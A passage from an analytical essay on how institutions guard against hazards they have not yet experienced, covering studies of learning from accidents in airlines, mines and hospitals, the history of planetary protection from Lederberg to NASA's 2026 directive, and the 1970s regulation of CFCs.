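In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data from 64 commercial airlines between 1990 and 2007 to study whether near misses change behaviour when the consequences are real. According to The Enterprise, a Utah business newspaper, airlines became safer after their own accidents and other airlines' accidents, but near misses helped only when there were obvious signs of risk.

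According to Georgetown University, airlines learned from near misses in categories that they recognised and that had caused accidents before. They apparently learned little from other near misses.

The university's example is Southwest Airlines Flight 1455. Its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a fairly short runway at Burbank, California, on 5 March 2000. The same kind of approach had worked before, but this time the aircraft went through a metal blast fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

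An unexperienced hazard cannot meet the second condition, because no accident has yet shown that the category is dangerous. The airline study is therefore probably the most relevant of the field statistics here, and it is discouraging. The airlines were heavily regulated and had professional safety departments and plenty of data, yet they still seem to have needed an accident before they took the warnings seriously. They had some excuse, because Madsen cites studies that found at least one potentially hazardous crew error on 68 per cent of commercial flights, and no airline can investigate all of those with equal care. Using previous accidents to decide which errors to investigate is reasonable, but it leaves out hazards that have not yet caused an accident.

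### How long the lesson lasts

In 2009, Peter Madsen published an analysis of 20,864 American coal mines between 1983 and 2006, a period with 938 fatal accidents. According to a summary from his university, BYU, a fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85 per cent over the next two years. The effect then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by 7 per cent for a year and then had no effect.

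The 85 per cent figure is probably less precise than it looks. Madsen says that a given mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years. At that rate, if nobody learned anything, the 938 accidents would be followed by only seven or eight more at the same mines within two years (938 × 2/250). Dangerous mines have more than their share of accidents, so the expected number is somewhat higher, but the estimate still depends on comparing small numbers of second accidents.

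Mines seem to sacrifice some productivity for safety after a disaster nearby. Economists who studied American underground coal mines found that productivity fell by 11 per cent in the second year after such a disaster. If sacrifices are better evidence of caution than rules are, this fall is good evidence that the mines' caution was real.

Madsen could not tell from his data why mines became safer or why they stopped being so. He suspects that a death reminds miners how dangerous their work is, so they pay more attention to existing procedures. He attributes the forgetting partly to staff turnover, which is 37 per cent a year in the industry. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 10 per cent of the original workforce (0.63⁵) would remain after five years. New recruits usually leave sooner than veterans, so the real share is probably higher, but turnover still roughly fits the timing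 of the forgetting. This also suggests that the lesson stayed in people's habits and memories, and that mines had not built it into anything more lasting.

Airlines' accident experience seems to lose value over a similar period. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, compared several assumptions about how long an accident remains useful to an airline. Their model fit best when it counted only the previous three years, giving full weight to last year's events, two-thirds to the year before's and one-third to the oldest.

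Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied orbital launches from 1957 to 2004 and found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. They also found that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly, and that the size of a failure affected how much an organisation learned.

### Accidents at other companies

An organisation that has had no disaster could in principle learn from another organisation's. BYU reports that in Madsen's mining data, a fatal accident reduced the chance of another by 85 per cent at the mine where it happened and by about 2.5 to 3 per cent at other American mines. The effect at other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because of new regulation, and then faded.

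The 3 per cent reduction is the effect of a single accident, and there were about 39 fatal accidents a year. If their effects multiplied, which is only an assumption, a year's accidents would together reduce the risk at other mines by more than 60 per cent. An industry may therefore learn a great deal from other people's accidents when they are frequent. It would learn much less from a single accident, and when a hazard has occurred only once in the world, people have at most one accident to learn from.

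Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines differ in whose accidents they learn from. Their data covered 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 American commercial airlines between 1983 and 1997. The average rate across airlines was about four events per 100,000 departures. Two coders sorted the causes into 23 categories, and the researchers measured how varied each airline's causes were using −Σ *P* ln *P*, where *P* is the share of causes in each category. An accident with one cause scores zero, and one with four causes in different categories scores 1.39.

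Airlines whose past events had more varied causes had fewer events later. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with about 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The same increase in the variety of causes across an airline's events was associated with about 1.7 fewer.

An airline executive told the researchers about two accidents at his airline. A pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. Because the accidents were so different, the airline looked for a deeper cause than individual carelessness. It found that pressure to depart on time had contributed to both.

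Variety mainly benefited airlines with few types of aircraft. Those with many types, usually the large carriers, improved as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that large carriers may have better access to industry information, have departments to analyse it, and face more pressure from regulators. But they measured the industry's experience by the total distance all airlines had flown, which also reflects better technology and new rules, so the result does not prove that anybody studied another airline's crash.

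### Regressions that find learning in random numbers

Some of this research may have overstated how much organisations learn. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a fault in a common regression method, which predicts whether the next attempt will fail from running totals of past successes and failures. If a higher total of failures goes with a lower chance of failing again, researchers usually conclude that the failures taught something. The paper reports a test of the method on random sequences of 1,000 attempts in which every attempt had the same 1 per cent chance of failure. The regression still showed apparent learning, although none was possible.

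The reason is how the totals grow. Between one failure and the next, the total of past successes climbs while the total of past failures stays the same, and each such stretch ends, by definition, with a failure. The regression therefore associates more past successes with a higher risk of failure. But the true risk is constant while both totals rise over time, so the regression has to offset that association by linking more past failures to a lower risk, which looks exactly like learning. The running totals also distort the usual tests of statistical significance, so false positives are far too common.

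The researchers then applied the standard method to data on American liver transplants and found about half as much apparent learning as in random data. After a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same hospital was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, from a base of just over 1 per cent. If staff had learned from the death, that risk should have fallen.

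This result does not rule out slower learning. Hospitals averaged about nine days between transplants, so the paper's longest comparison, which went back ten operations, covered about three months. An investigation and a change of procedure can easily take longer.

The paper lists the launch study and the 2002 airline study as examples of similar methods, without claiming to refute them. The launch study is more vulnerable to the criticism because it used running totals of successes and failures. In the airline study, Haunschild and Sullivan counted events over a moving three-year window, which is close to the paper's recommended remedy, and their main result concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of accidents. The mining study is not on the list, and the fault would not easily produce its finding of an effect that disappears after five years, because a running total never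 goes down.

Fieldwork had already given reasons to doubt that organisations learn from their failures. The management scholar Amy Edmondson, whom the paper quotes, asks executives what share of failures in their organisations deserve blame. They usually answer 2 to 5 per cent, but say that they treat 70 to 90 per cent as blameworthy. Staff who expect blame do not report failures, so nobody else can learn from those failures. In an earlier study of nursing, Tucker and Edmondson concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems their workers met every day.

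### Hospitals that copied high-reliability organisations

Hospitals have tried to improve by adopting the habits that Weick and Sutcliffe drew from aircraft carriers and other high-reliability organisations. A 2018 evaluation of one of the programmes that began around 2007 recorded that serious safety events fell steadily to zero over nine years. The hospital defined such an event as a departure from the standard of care that reaches a patient and causes more than minor or minimal temporary harm.

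Induction, departmental training and safety coaches taught staff to report unusual occurrences. A risk specialist reviewed each report and asked the chief medical officer for an investigation if a patient might have been harmed or a hazard seemed possible. Doctors had no formal training in the system and most often told nurses what had happened, and the nurses entered the reports.

If the fall is real, it is a much larger improvement than one would expect from most of the statistics above. But the record covers only one programme, with no comparable hospitals that did not adopt it, so we cannot separate the programme's effects from other changes in medicine over those nine years. Several safety measures were also introduced at different times during the decline, which makes it hard to credit any one of them.

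The counting is a more serious problem. The hospital's own staff decided which reports counted as serious, based on their view of the standard of care. If that view shifted over the years, or if they came to want a lower number, the count could reach zero without patients being any safer. Independent reviewers could test this by classifying old and new reports together without knowing the dates. If they still found a fall, it would be impressive, because better reporting should have made the count rise.

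Hospitals also suit these habits, because patients come to harm often enough for staff to practise reporting and to learn within months whether a change has helped.

### From recurring hazards to a first catastrophe

All these studies concern hazards that recur, and some of their methods work only for such hazards. Haunschild and Sullivan had 2,710 yearly observations of airlines, but in 929 of them the airline had suffered no accident or incident in the previous three years. With no causes to measure in those cases, they had to leave them out of the main analysis and correct for the omission statistically. An institution facing a hazard it has never experienced also has no accidents or incidents of its own from which to measure causes.

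The lessons also depend on earlier accidents. If Madsen is right about coal miners, they return to existing procedures after a death, and many of those procedures exist because miners died before. People who fear a catastrophe that has never happened may have no proven procedure to return to. After a minor accident, they may remember to be careful but not know what to be careful about.

The laboratory results on described odds apply more directly, since a description is the only way to learn about something that nobody has experienced. People who read about a rare loss tend to give it plenty of weight, which is encouraging. However, the students in Haifa read exact odds and had no reason to doubt them, whereas experts on an unexperienced hazard may disagree about the odds by a factor of a thousand. In the later experiments, people who began cautiously also changed their minds after a few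 uneventful rounds. An organisation that takes precautions because of a forecast can expect similar pressure to relax them with every quiet year.

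## Planetary protection from 1956 to 2026

Planetary protection is the effort to prevent the contamination of one world by life from another. *Forward contamination* is the transfer of organisms from Earth to another planet or moon, where they could spread or be mistaken for native life. *Back contamination* is the transfer of alien organisms to Earth. Nobody has shown that an Earth microbe has grown on another world, or that alien microbes exist. Even so, scientists agreed on a numerical limit for forward contamination within seven years of the first satellite, and three years later a treaty covered both kinds of contamination.

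### Lederberg's warning

The International Astronautical Federation, an association of space societies, tried to coordinate work against interplanetary contamination in 1956, a year before the first satellite reached orbit (National Academies, *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes*, 2018). The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg contributed more than the federation did to the campaign that led to actual rules.

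Lederberg was visiting Melbourne when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. As Lederberg (1976) recalled in *Memo on Initial Interest in Planetary Quarantine*, he stopped in Calcutta the following month to see the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, arriving on the night of a lunar eclipse. Several dinner guests were pro-Soviet and almost gleeful at the idea that the Soviets might mark the eclipse with another launch, perhaps at the Moon. The evening made Lederberg think hard about how far politics would outweigh science in space exploration.

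Back in Wisconsin in December 1957, Lederberg wrote a one-page note, *Lunar Biology?* (Lederberg, 1957). He conceded that life probably could not persist on the Moon, but thought lunar dust might contain a few viable spores, most likely thrown up from Earth by volcanoes. Finding them would be the most direct test of an old theory that life can travel between worlds. He worried that if a probe crashed on the Moon with bacteria aboard, nobody could trust the test, and he asked for a committee of experts to advise governments. In letters to the US National Academy of Sciences he also raised the possibility of a "cosmic catastrophe", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science*, and called for sterilising outgoing spacecraft and quarantining returning ones.

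Within weeks, on 8 February 1958, the council of the National Academy of Sciences (1958) passed a resolution urging scientists to plan carefully so that the first missions did not "make impossible forever after critical scientific experiments". It also asked the International Council of Scientific Unions to study the problem. The international council set up the Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration (CETEX), with delegates from seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. After a two-day meeting in May, the committee's rapporteur sent Lederberg the draft recommendations on biological contamination for comment (CETEX, 1958). CETEX called for a code of conduct, and the international council then created the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which has issued the guidance on planetary protection ever since.

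Timing helped a great deal. Lederberg noted that all this happened before the government turned an older aeronautics agency into NASA, and that this gave the Academy "a remarkable degree of influence" over early policy. No civilian agency yet had a schedule to defend or a half-built spacecraft that would have to be modified.

It also mattered that the scientists asking for caution wanted to explore space themselves, and contamination would ruin their own experiments. Lederberg later joined the team that prepared experiments for the Viking landers on Mars. He had an unusually direct interest in preventing a harm nobody had seen, and he belonged to the small community that could do something about it.

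### The 1964 limit and Article IX

NASA adopted policies for the Moon, Mars and Venus in 1963, and COSPAR followed in 1964. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, the probability of "a single viable organism aboard" had to be below 1 in 10,000 for any spacecraft meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere. Spacecraft meant only to fly past or orbit a planet did not have to be sterilised if the chance of accidentally hitting it was no more than 3 in 100,000.

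The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 turned the general aim into international law. Article IX requires governments to explore space without causing "harmful contamination" of other worlds or letting material they bring back harm the Earth's environment. Article VI makes each government responsible for supervising its private companies and citizens in space. The treaty does not define harmful contamination, set numerical limits or mention COSPAR, whose guidance is not legally binding. Governments have nevertheless used that guidance for five decades to meet their obligations, and the National Academies found no serious dispute in that time over what Article IX meant or whether anyone had broken it.

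### The risk budget

Planners in the 1960s treated contamination as a chain of events and multiplied the chances of each one:

*P* = *N* × *R* × *S* × *I* × *E* × *G*

*P* is the probability that a mission contaminates the planet. *N* is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and *R* is the fraction that remain afterwards. *S* is the chance that an organism survives the journey, *I* is the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, *E* is the chance that the organism escapes from the hardware, and *G* is the chance that it then grows. The formula holds when *P* is small. Once policy fixes *P*, estimates of *N*, *S*, *I*, *E* and *G* determine how thoroughly engineers must sterilise the spacecraft.

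The limits also had to work for a whole programme of missions. In 1965 the astronomer Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman assumed that 60 landers would go to Mars. If each carries an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the total risk across all 60 is about 0.6 per cent (1 − 0.9999⁶⁰).

In 1969 COSPAR limited the total risk of contaminating each planet to 1 in 1,000 over the "period of biological exploration", the time scientists would need to search it for life. Countries were to share this allowance. A risk of 0.6 per cent is six times the limit, and 60 equal missions would each have to stay below about 1 in 60,000. The 1964 and 1969 limits can still be consistent, because the first applied to an organism being aboard the spacecraft and the second to one growing on the planet. If an organism aboard had a one-in-ten chance of surviving, escaping and growing, the total risk of contamination would be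 0.06 per cent, which is within the 1969 limit.

*G*, the chance of growth on Mars, was the least certain term. Engineers could estimate the chance of a crash from the record of earlier crashes, and the chance of escape from models of the hardware. Nobody had comparable evidence for *G*, and estimates published between 1964 and 1978 differed by up to ten orders of magnitude.

Estimates of contamination risk depended heavily on the chance of growth. A 1978 report by the National Research Council put this chance below 1 in 10 billion on the open surface of Mars away from the poles, and at 1 in 10 million on the polar caps. If a lander carried 300,000 bacterial spores and, pessimistically, all of them reached the ground alive and escaped, the risk of contamination on the open surface would be at most 3 in 100,000, which meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 without heat sterilisation. On a polar cap,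 the same lander would have a 3 per cent risk, 300 times the limit. The council's experts had arrived at these growth figures subjectively, according to the National Academies, and other scientists disputed them.

### From probabilities to categories

In 1982 NASA proposed giving up the calculation, and COSPAR agreed in 1984. The new policy sorted missions into categories by destination and type. Missions to bodies of no interest for the origin of life had no requirements. Where contamination was only a remote concern, the requirements were mostly documentation. Mars orbiters had to limit the chance of a crash, and landers had to limit the microbes they carried. Missions bringing samples back to Earth had their own category.

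Later revisions tied the limits for landers to the Viking missions of the 1970s. A lander with no instruments for detecting living organisms may carry up to 300 spores per square metre and 300,000 across all its surfaces, which was Viking's level before heating. A lander that looks for life must meet the level Viking reached after dry-heat treatment, equivalent to 30 spores, or at least have its sample-handling parts sterilised.

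A technician can check a spore limit by heating a sample to 80°C, incubating it for three days and counting the colonies. Outsiders could verify this count, but they could not verify estimates of growth on Mars. The count is a poor measure of the hazard, however, because culture methods can miss as much as 99 per cent of the microbes in a population. The limit also still depends on an estimate of growth, since anyone who considers 300,000 spores acceptable is assuming that they are very unlikely to grow.

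By 1992 the National Research Council thought the chance of Earth microbes growing on Mars was "so small as to be of no consequence". It still wanted clean landers, because microbes left by one mission could cause a later mission's instruments to falsely detect life. By then the main purpose of the Mars rules was to protect the search for life, which was much closer to the concern in Lederberg's note about lunar dust than to the cosmic catastrophe he had warned of.

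### The Apollo quarantine

The Moon landings were the most severe test of precautions against back contamination. Carl Sagan warned in 1962 that astronauts might bring back deadly organisms. Most scientists dismissed the idea, but no politician would publicly accept even a remote risk, according to *Prologue*, the magazine of the US National Archives. In July 1964, NASA's design for its lunar sample building still included no quarantine, according to a timeline in the National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002).

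A conference of government agencies and scientists that year changed the plan. It concluded that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon, and that negative results would show only that nobody had found any. Taken literally, this set a burden of proof that no number of sterile rocks could meet. According to the official history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the conference advised isolating the astronauts for at least three weeks and examining the samples behind an absolute biological barrier.

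NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to quarantine the astronauts and the samples. The historian Dagomar Degroot used archives to reconstruct what happened there in a 2023 study in the journal *Isis*. The quarantine cost well over $100 million, according to Fast Company's *NASA’s Apollo 11 moon quarantine was hiding a dangerous secret*, but it did not work. The sealed glove boxes leaked, and 24 workers were exposed to lunar material, according to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*.

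NASA knew about many of the faults beforehand. An inspection in December 1968 listed 140 deficiencies in the laboratory, and containment failed in every laboratory in the building during a rehearsal the following March. Autoclaves, which sterilise equipment with steam, repeatedly filled with water. Under the medical rules, a gravely ill astronaut would have gone to hospital, breaking quarantine even if the illness came from the Moon. NASA nevertheless told the public that it was taking every precaution.

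Containment was weaker on the way to Houston than in the laboratory. The capsule vented cabin air into the atmosphere during descent so that the crew could breathe, and divers opened it in the Pacific to let them out. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts that scientists outside the government had complained about gaps in the recovery plan early in 1968. NASA responded with vacuum cleaning in flight and isolation suits for the crew, but kept the vents and the open hatch. Degroot, quoted in IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*, judged that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed".

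The quarantine can be read as a display, a physical version of a fantasy document. NASA's stated objectives lend this some support, since they included both containing lunar material and making sure that the programme's operations "were least compromised". When containment conflicted with the crew's safety or the launch date, NASA relaxed containment.

NASA's quarantine can reasonably be defended. Space.com's *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* acknowledges that NASA knew the risk was extremely low. Officials aimed to slow the release of any lunar organism, since they did not expect to contain it for ever. A three-week delay might have been enough to notice that the astronauts were ill and begin work on a treatment. Ray, in *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, sees the episode as a rare case of a government taking an abstract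 argument seriously and spending heavily to act on it. The laboratory was of little use for protecting the public if the danger was imaginary, so the spending is hard to dismiss as pure show.

The defence works better for some organisms than for others. A leaky quarantine would still have prevented most of the danger from a microbe that could spread only from an infected astronaut. But a microbe that could multiply in seawater would have escaped through the open hatch before the crew reached Houston, and the laboratory could have done nothing about it. Partial containment is also less effective against something that reproduces than against a poison, where stopping 90 per cent of the material prevents roughly 90 per cent of the harm.

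The caution was real but came second to the landing. That may have been the right order, since the danger was so improbable and the alternative risked suffocating three men. But it doesn't excuse the public assurances. A government can defend a partial precaution while saying that it is partial, and Congress and the public could not weigh the remaining risk if NASA would not admit to it.

The warning was a false alarm. Scientists found nothing living in the rocks from the Moon, and NASA and COSPAR stopped applying the strictest rules to lunar samples, despite the conference's principle that negative results prove nothing.

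### Why governments complied

The National Academies attributed the smooth working of Article IX partly to favourable conditions. Few countries sent missions that could contaminate anything. The United States was by far the leading power in planetary exploration and supported the rules. After Apollo, all planetary missions were robotic, and robotic spacecraft can be sterilised with heat. The rules covered only biological and organic contamination. No private company had sent a mission that raised the issue.

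American leadership probably mattered most. COSPAR could not enforce its guidance, but NASA required foreign agencies to follow it whenever they used NASA's equipment, and many wanted to use that equipment. NASA also supplied nearly all of the guidance's content. COSPAR adopted NASA's policies in 1964, 1969, 1970 and 1984, and made further changes on NASA's advice in 1994, 2002, 2008 and 2017. An international norm that depends this heavily on one agency is likely to change when that agency changes its policy.

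Compliance was also fairly cheap, and a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a mission. In April 2026, the European Space Agency estimated that protective measures accounted for up to about 5 per cent of the cost of its Rosalind Franklin Mars rover and less than 1 per cent of the cost of its Trace Gas Orbiter (Blizovsky 2026, *לקראת משימות מאוישות*, "Towards Crewed Missions").

Several of these conditions were weakening by 2018. The National Academies warned that American law did not settle which agency would supervise a private flight to Mars, and that sending people there would raise hard questions about what "harmful contamination" means. The paper *Space Research Ethics* argues that contamination is certain the moment an astronaut walks on Mars, which would make COSPAR's plans for the planet obsolete.

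### NASA and COSPAR revise the rules

COSPAR (2024) had already softened its policy, replacing "requirements" with "guidelines" and stating for the first time that missions could tailor them. In January 2026 NASA asked it to go further. In *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*, Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026) told COSPAR's planetary protection panel that the existing rules could not handle crewed missions or robotic craft with more than 1,500 square metres of surface. Astronauts cannot be sterilised, and a robotic craft with 1,500 square metres of surface would carry 450,000 spores at the permitted 300 per square metre, 50 per cent more than the total limit allows.

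NASA was open about the political setting. At the same meeting, *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) presented a new administrator's objectives alongside a presidential order on "American space superiority".

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, issued a directive, and Cowing (2026) published its text on 29 September in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*. NASA would move away from detailed limits on microbes and towards models of how contamination happens. It would immediately return to what Isaacman called the original limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination per mission. Missions actively looking for life would keep their existing requirements. NASA's planetary protection officer was to recommend by December 2026 how to carry out the wider reform. Isaacman also wrote that NASA hoped to "further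 reduce this threshold", which read literally means a stricter limit, though he gave no figure.

Parts of the directive's history are doubtful. Isaacman described the 1964 limit as a cap on the chance of exposing another world to life that could "survive and proliferate". COSPAR's resolution capped the chance of a viable organism being aboard at all, which is much harder to meet. If one organism in a thousand would survive, escape and grow, the old limit would allow a contamination risk of 1 in 10 million per mission, and NASA's version allows 1 in 10,000. A return to the original number is therefore not a return to the original rule. (Viking itself would have failed the 1964 wording, with its 30 spores, but COSPAR had by then moved to limiting contamination.)

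Isaacman also stated that the figure of 1 in 10,000 was "simply based on the limits of dry-heat sterilization technology". This is plausible, since the 1964 resolution set a "sterilization level", and a committee may well have asked for the most thorough sterilization that ovens could achieve. The National Academies do not mention this origin. They say that planners, at least by 1969, wanted the total risk from all expected missions to remain small. Even if the number did begin as an engineering limit, that would mean only that nobody had derived it from the harm, and the right number could still be higher or lower.

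There is a similar problem with the directive's claim that the "original 50-year" period of biological exploration is closing. COSPAR's 1969 documents used a 20-year period, from 1968 to 1988, and the current 50-year period restarts with each launch. According to slides on COSPAR's work presented in 2026, the period was originally meant to cover 100 missions to Mars, and the number so far is "far from" that intent. Countries have attempted just over 60, of which about 24 reached the planet's vicinity and 10 landed softly.

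COSPAR's panel endorsed a similar but more cautious change on the day the directive appeared, according to the announcement reproduced in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026). Under the proposal, missions to Mars could either follow the existing rules or use a model to show that the probability of contamination is no more than 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. The proposal followed a year of consultation and then went to COSPAR's governing bureau for final approval.

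### Learning or erosion

People who adopt a rule in ignorance should revise it as they learn more, and there are good scientific reasons to revise the Mars limits. A committee of the National Academies judged them suitably conservative for a time when little was known, but too inflexible for what scientists know now. Spore counts give little information about microbes adapted to extreme conditions, and they don't account for whatever kills microbes after landing. There is also precedent for using probabilities. According to *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest*, missions to the outer moons continued to use them after Mars missions had moved to counting spores.

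Only some of the rules have been relaxed. Under European rules, the chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle on Earth must still be no more than one in a million over the first 100 years (Stoll, 2026). Some people want stricter precautions against back contamination. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes a specialist in invasive species and a former Pentagon strategist who are pressing NASA to build a containment laboratory on the Moon. It makes sense to guard the Earth more strictly than Mars, where contamination would most likely spoil a scientific experiment.

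The order of events counts against calling NASA's 2026 directive learning. After Apollo, the agencies relaxed the rules once scientists had studied the lunar samples. This time NASA announced the new limit while a team called M-FORCE was still reassessing the chances of release, survival and growth on Mars. That work was due to run from September to November (Cowing, 2026, *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*). In June, a National Academies committee had met partly to propose the research that a model of those chances might still need (Astrobiology, 2026, *Committee on Planetary Protection (CoPP) (Virtual Meeting June 1-2, 2026)*). COSPAR dropped probabilities in 1984 because nobody could estimate growth, and the directive contains no better estimate.

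The exemption for missions that look for life also leaves a gap, because it keeps only those missions' own equipment clean. Another spacecraft could still contaminate ground that a later mission will search. Dead microbes can also cause misleading readings, and a limit on organisms that survive and multiply does not cover them.

Growth estimates span ten orders of magnitude, so a modeller who wants a mission to pass can probably find a defensible one that allows it. During an earlier dispute over loosening the Mars rules, a critic told Scientific American that everyone eager to explore space has a conflict of interest, because none of them welcomes higher costs or a slower pace. He wanted agencies that override the science for a programme to say so openly. Blizovsky also points out that a model is only as good as its assumptions and the way people test them.

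So far the change looks more like an erosion of caution than learning. The scientific objections to counting spores are decades old, and the new factor in 2026 was an administration in a hurry to send people to Mars. The estimates could still justify the new limit. The case would be stronger if they required stricter measures at some landing sites, because a team working towards a fixed answer would be unlikely to reach that result. M-FORCE's members come mostly from universities and research institutes, and its steering committee consists of NASA staff. The team met in Cleveland in October and was to report to Isaacman within weeks, according to Cowing (2026), in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*. NASA said it would release the findings to other scientists "once approved".

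## Regulating CFCs before ozone loss was observed

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists developed them in the 1920s to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, solvents and insulating foam. The American CFC industry was worth $8 billion by the 1960s, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021).

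Restricting the CFC industry was a much bigger step than heat-sterilizing a few spacecraft. But the United States and Sweden banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on a theory, years before anyone reported the ozone loss over Antarctica. When an international treaty followed in 1987, scientists knew of the Antarctic loss but had not established its cause. Historians disagree about whether the treaty was a precaution against a disaster or a response to one.

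### From the spray can to the stratosphere

The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, and absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland explained how CFCs could damage it. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, which is also why they are safe to use in a kitchen. Over several years, air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then reacts in two steps:

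Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together the two steps turn an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can react with another ozone molecule. Chemists call this catalysis. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way before another reaction binds it into a different compound.

The damage would also be slow to reverse. Willi and colleagues put the average atmospheric lifetimes of the two most common CFCs at 52 and 102 years. If all emissions stopped today, about 38 per cent of the first gas (*e*^(−50/52)) and 61 per cent of the second (*e*^(−50/102)) would still be in the atmosphere in 50 years. Scientists in the 1970s expected noticeable ozone loss only in the middle of the twenty-first century. If governments had waited to see that loss before acting, the CFCs would have stayed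 in the atmosphere for generations afterwards.

### Supersonic aircraft

Atmospheric chemists already knew about catalytic ozone loss because of a dispute over aircraft. In 1970 and 1971, Halstead Harrison and Harold Johnston warned that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust of a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. A large American study confirmed in 1975 that the exhaust was a threat, and also found that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone six times as efficiently.

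Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, four years before this study appeared, after a debate in which cost and noise mattered more than ozone. These dates fit badly with the claim by Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, that the study and related warnings ended American plans for supersonic fleets. The dispute over supersonic aircraft contributed more to the CFC case, where it served as surrogate experience because it left behind researchers who could check Molina and Rowland's chemistry quickly.

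Some CFC manufacturers took an interest in their product's environmental effects even earlier. In 1972 the chemical company DuPont invited its competitors to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons. DuPont wrote that the world was releasing almost a billion pounds of these gases a year and that it was "prudent that we investigate any effects" on plants and animals. Nineteen companies set up a joint panel that eventually spent at least $20 million on outside research. The panel was a form of precaution, set up before anyone had suggested a specific harm, but it committed the companies only to research. They reacted very differently when the findings threatened their sales.

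### Boycotts and the 1978 bans

Molina and Rowland's paper attracted little public attention at first. Later in 1974, the two scientists held a press conference with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. They warned that losing even 10 per cent of the ozone layer could cause up to 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. In 1975 an international group of experts convened by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, also recognised the danger, though according to WMO (2025) it asked for more research and observation.

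The aerosol industry fought back. CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements disputing the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. Andersen and colleagues also describe efforts to blacklist academics and discourage federal funding of ozone research. Several of these authors helped run the later treaty and write as its supporters, but they cite independent histories for these events.

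DuPont's response was more measured. In its 1975 advertisements, it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. The company did not say what evidence would be enough or who would decide.

Meanwhile consumers began to boycott CFC sprays, and Oregon and the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor acted against them. SC Johnson, which made household sprays, then sold cans with other propellants and advertised against its competitors' CFCs, and Gillette later did the same. The campaign worked so well that almost every American company had switched before the federal ban.

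Sweden announced its ban in January 1978, and three American agencies announced theirs in March. The American ban covered CFCs only as propellants, so companies could still put them in spray cans as solvents or active ingredients, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's chronology *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The ban also exempted medical sprays and other uses that the agencies considered essential.

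These bans came before ozone loss was observed, which makes them a clear case of caution before harm, but people gave up little for them. The new propellants were much cheaper than CFCs, and Willi and colleagues write that few consumers noticed the change. The companies that switched bought CFCs rather than making them, so they could stop buying from the chemical producers at little cost, while switching was harder for DuPont, which sold CFCs.

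The bans still covered a large part of the problem, since cosmetic and household sprays accounted for about 58 per cent of CFC sales in 1976. If every country had stopped using them, other uses would have had to grow 2.4-fold to restore total sales, which takes about 13 years at 7 per cent annual growth. But only a few countries acted, and growth in refrigeration, foam and other uses soon offset their cuts.

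### Why Europe did less

Most European governments did little in the 1970s, although they had the same scientific papers and their companies sold the same products. In 1980 the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, told its members to reduce CFC use in aerosols by 30 per cent from the 1976 level and to add no production capacity. European factories already had spare capacity, so the limit on capacity was easy to meet.

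A lack of substitutes cannot explain why most European governments did not follow the American ban on CFC sprays. After the ban, European companies sold CFC-free sprays in the United States while telling their own governments that no alternatives were available.

Public pressure differed much more. American campaigners could target a visible product that shoppers could refuse to buy, and years of argument over supersonic aircraft had made ozone a familiar subject. In Britain and France, that argument had threatened Concorde, which both governments had funded, and this may have made officials suspicious of American warnings about ozone. Industry structure also mattered. No large European brand seems to have done what SC Johnson did, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the main British producer, remained sceptical of the science even after the 1987 treaty.

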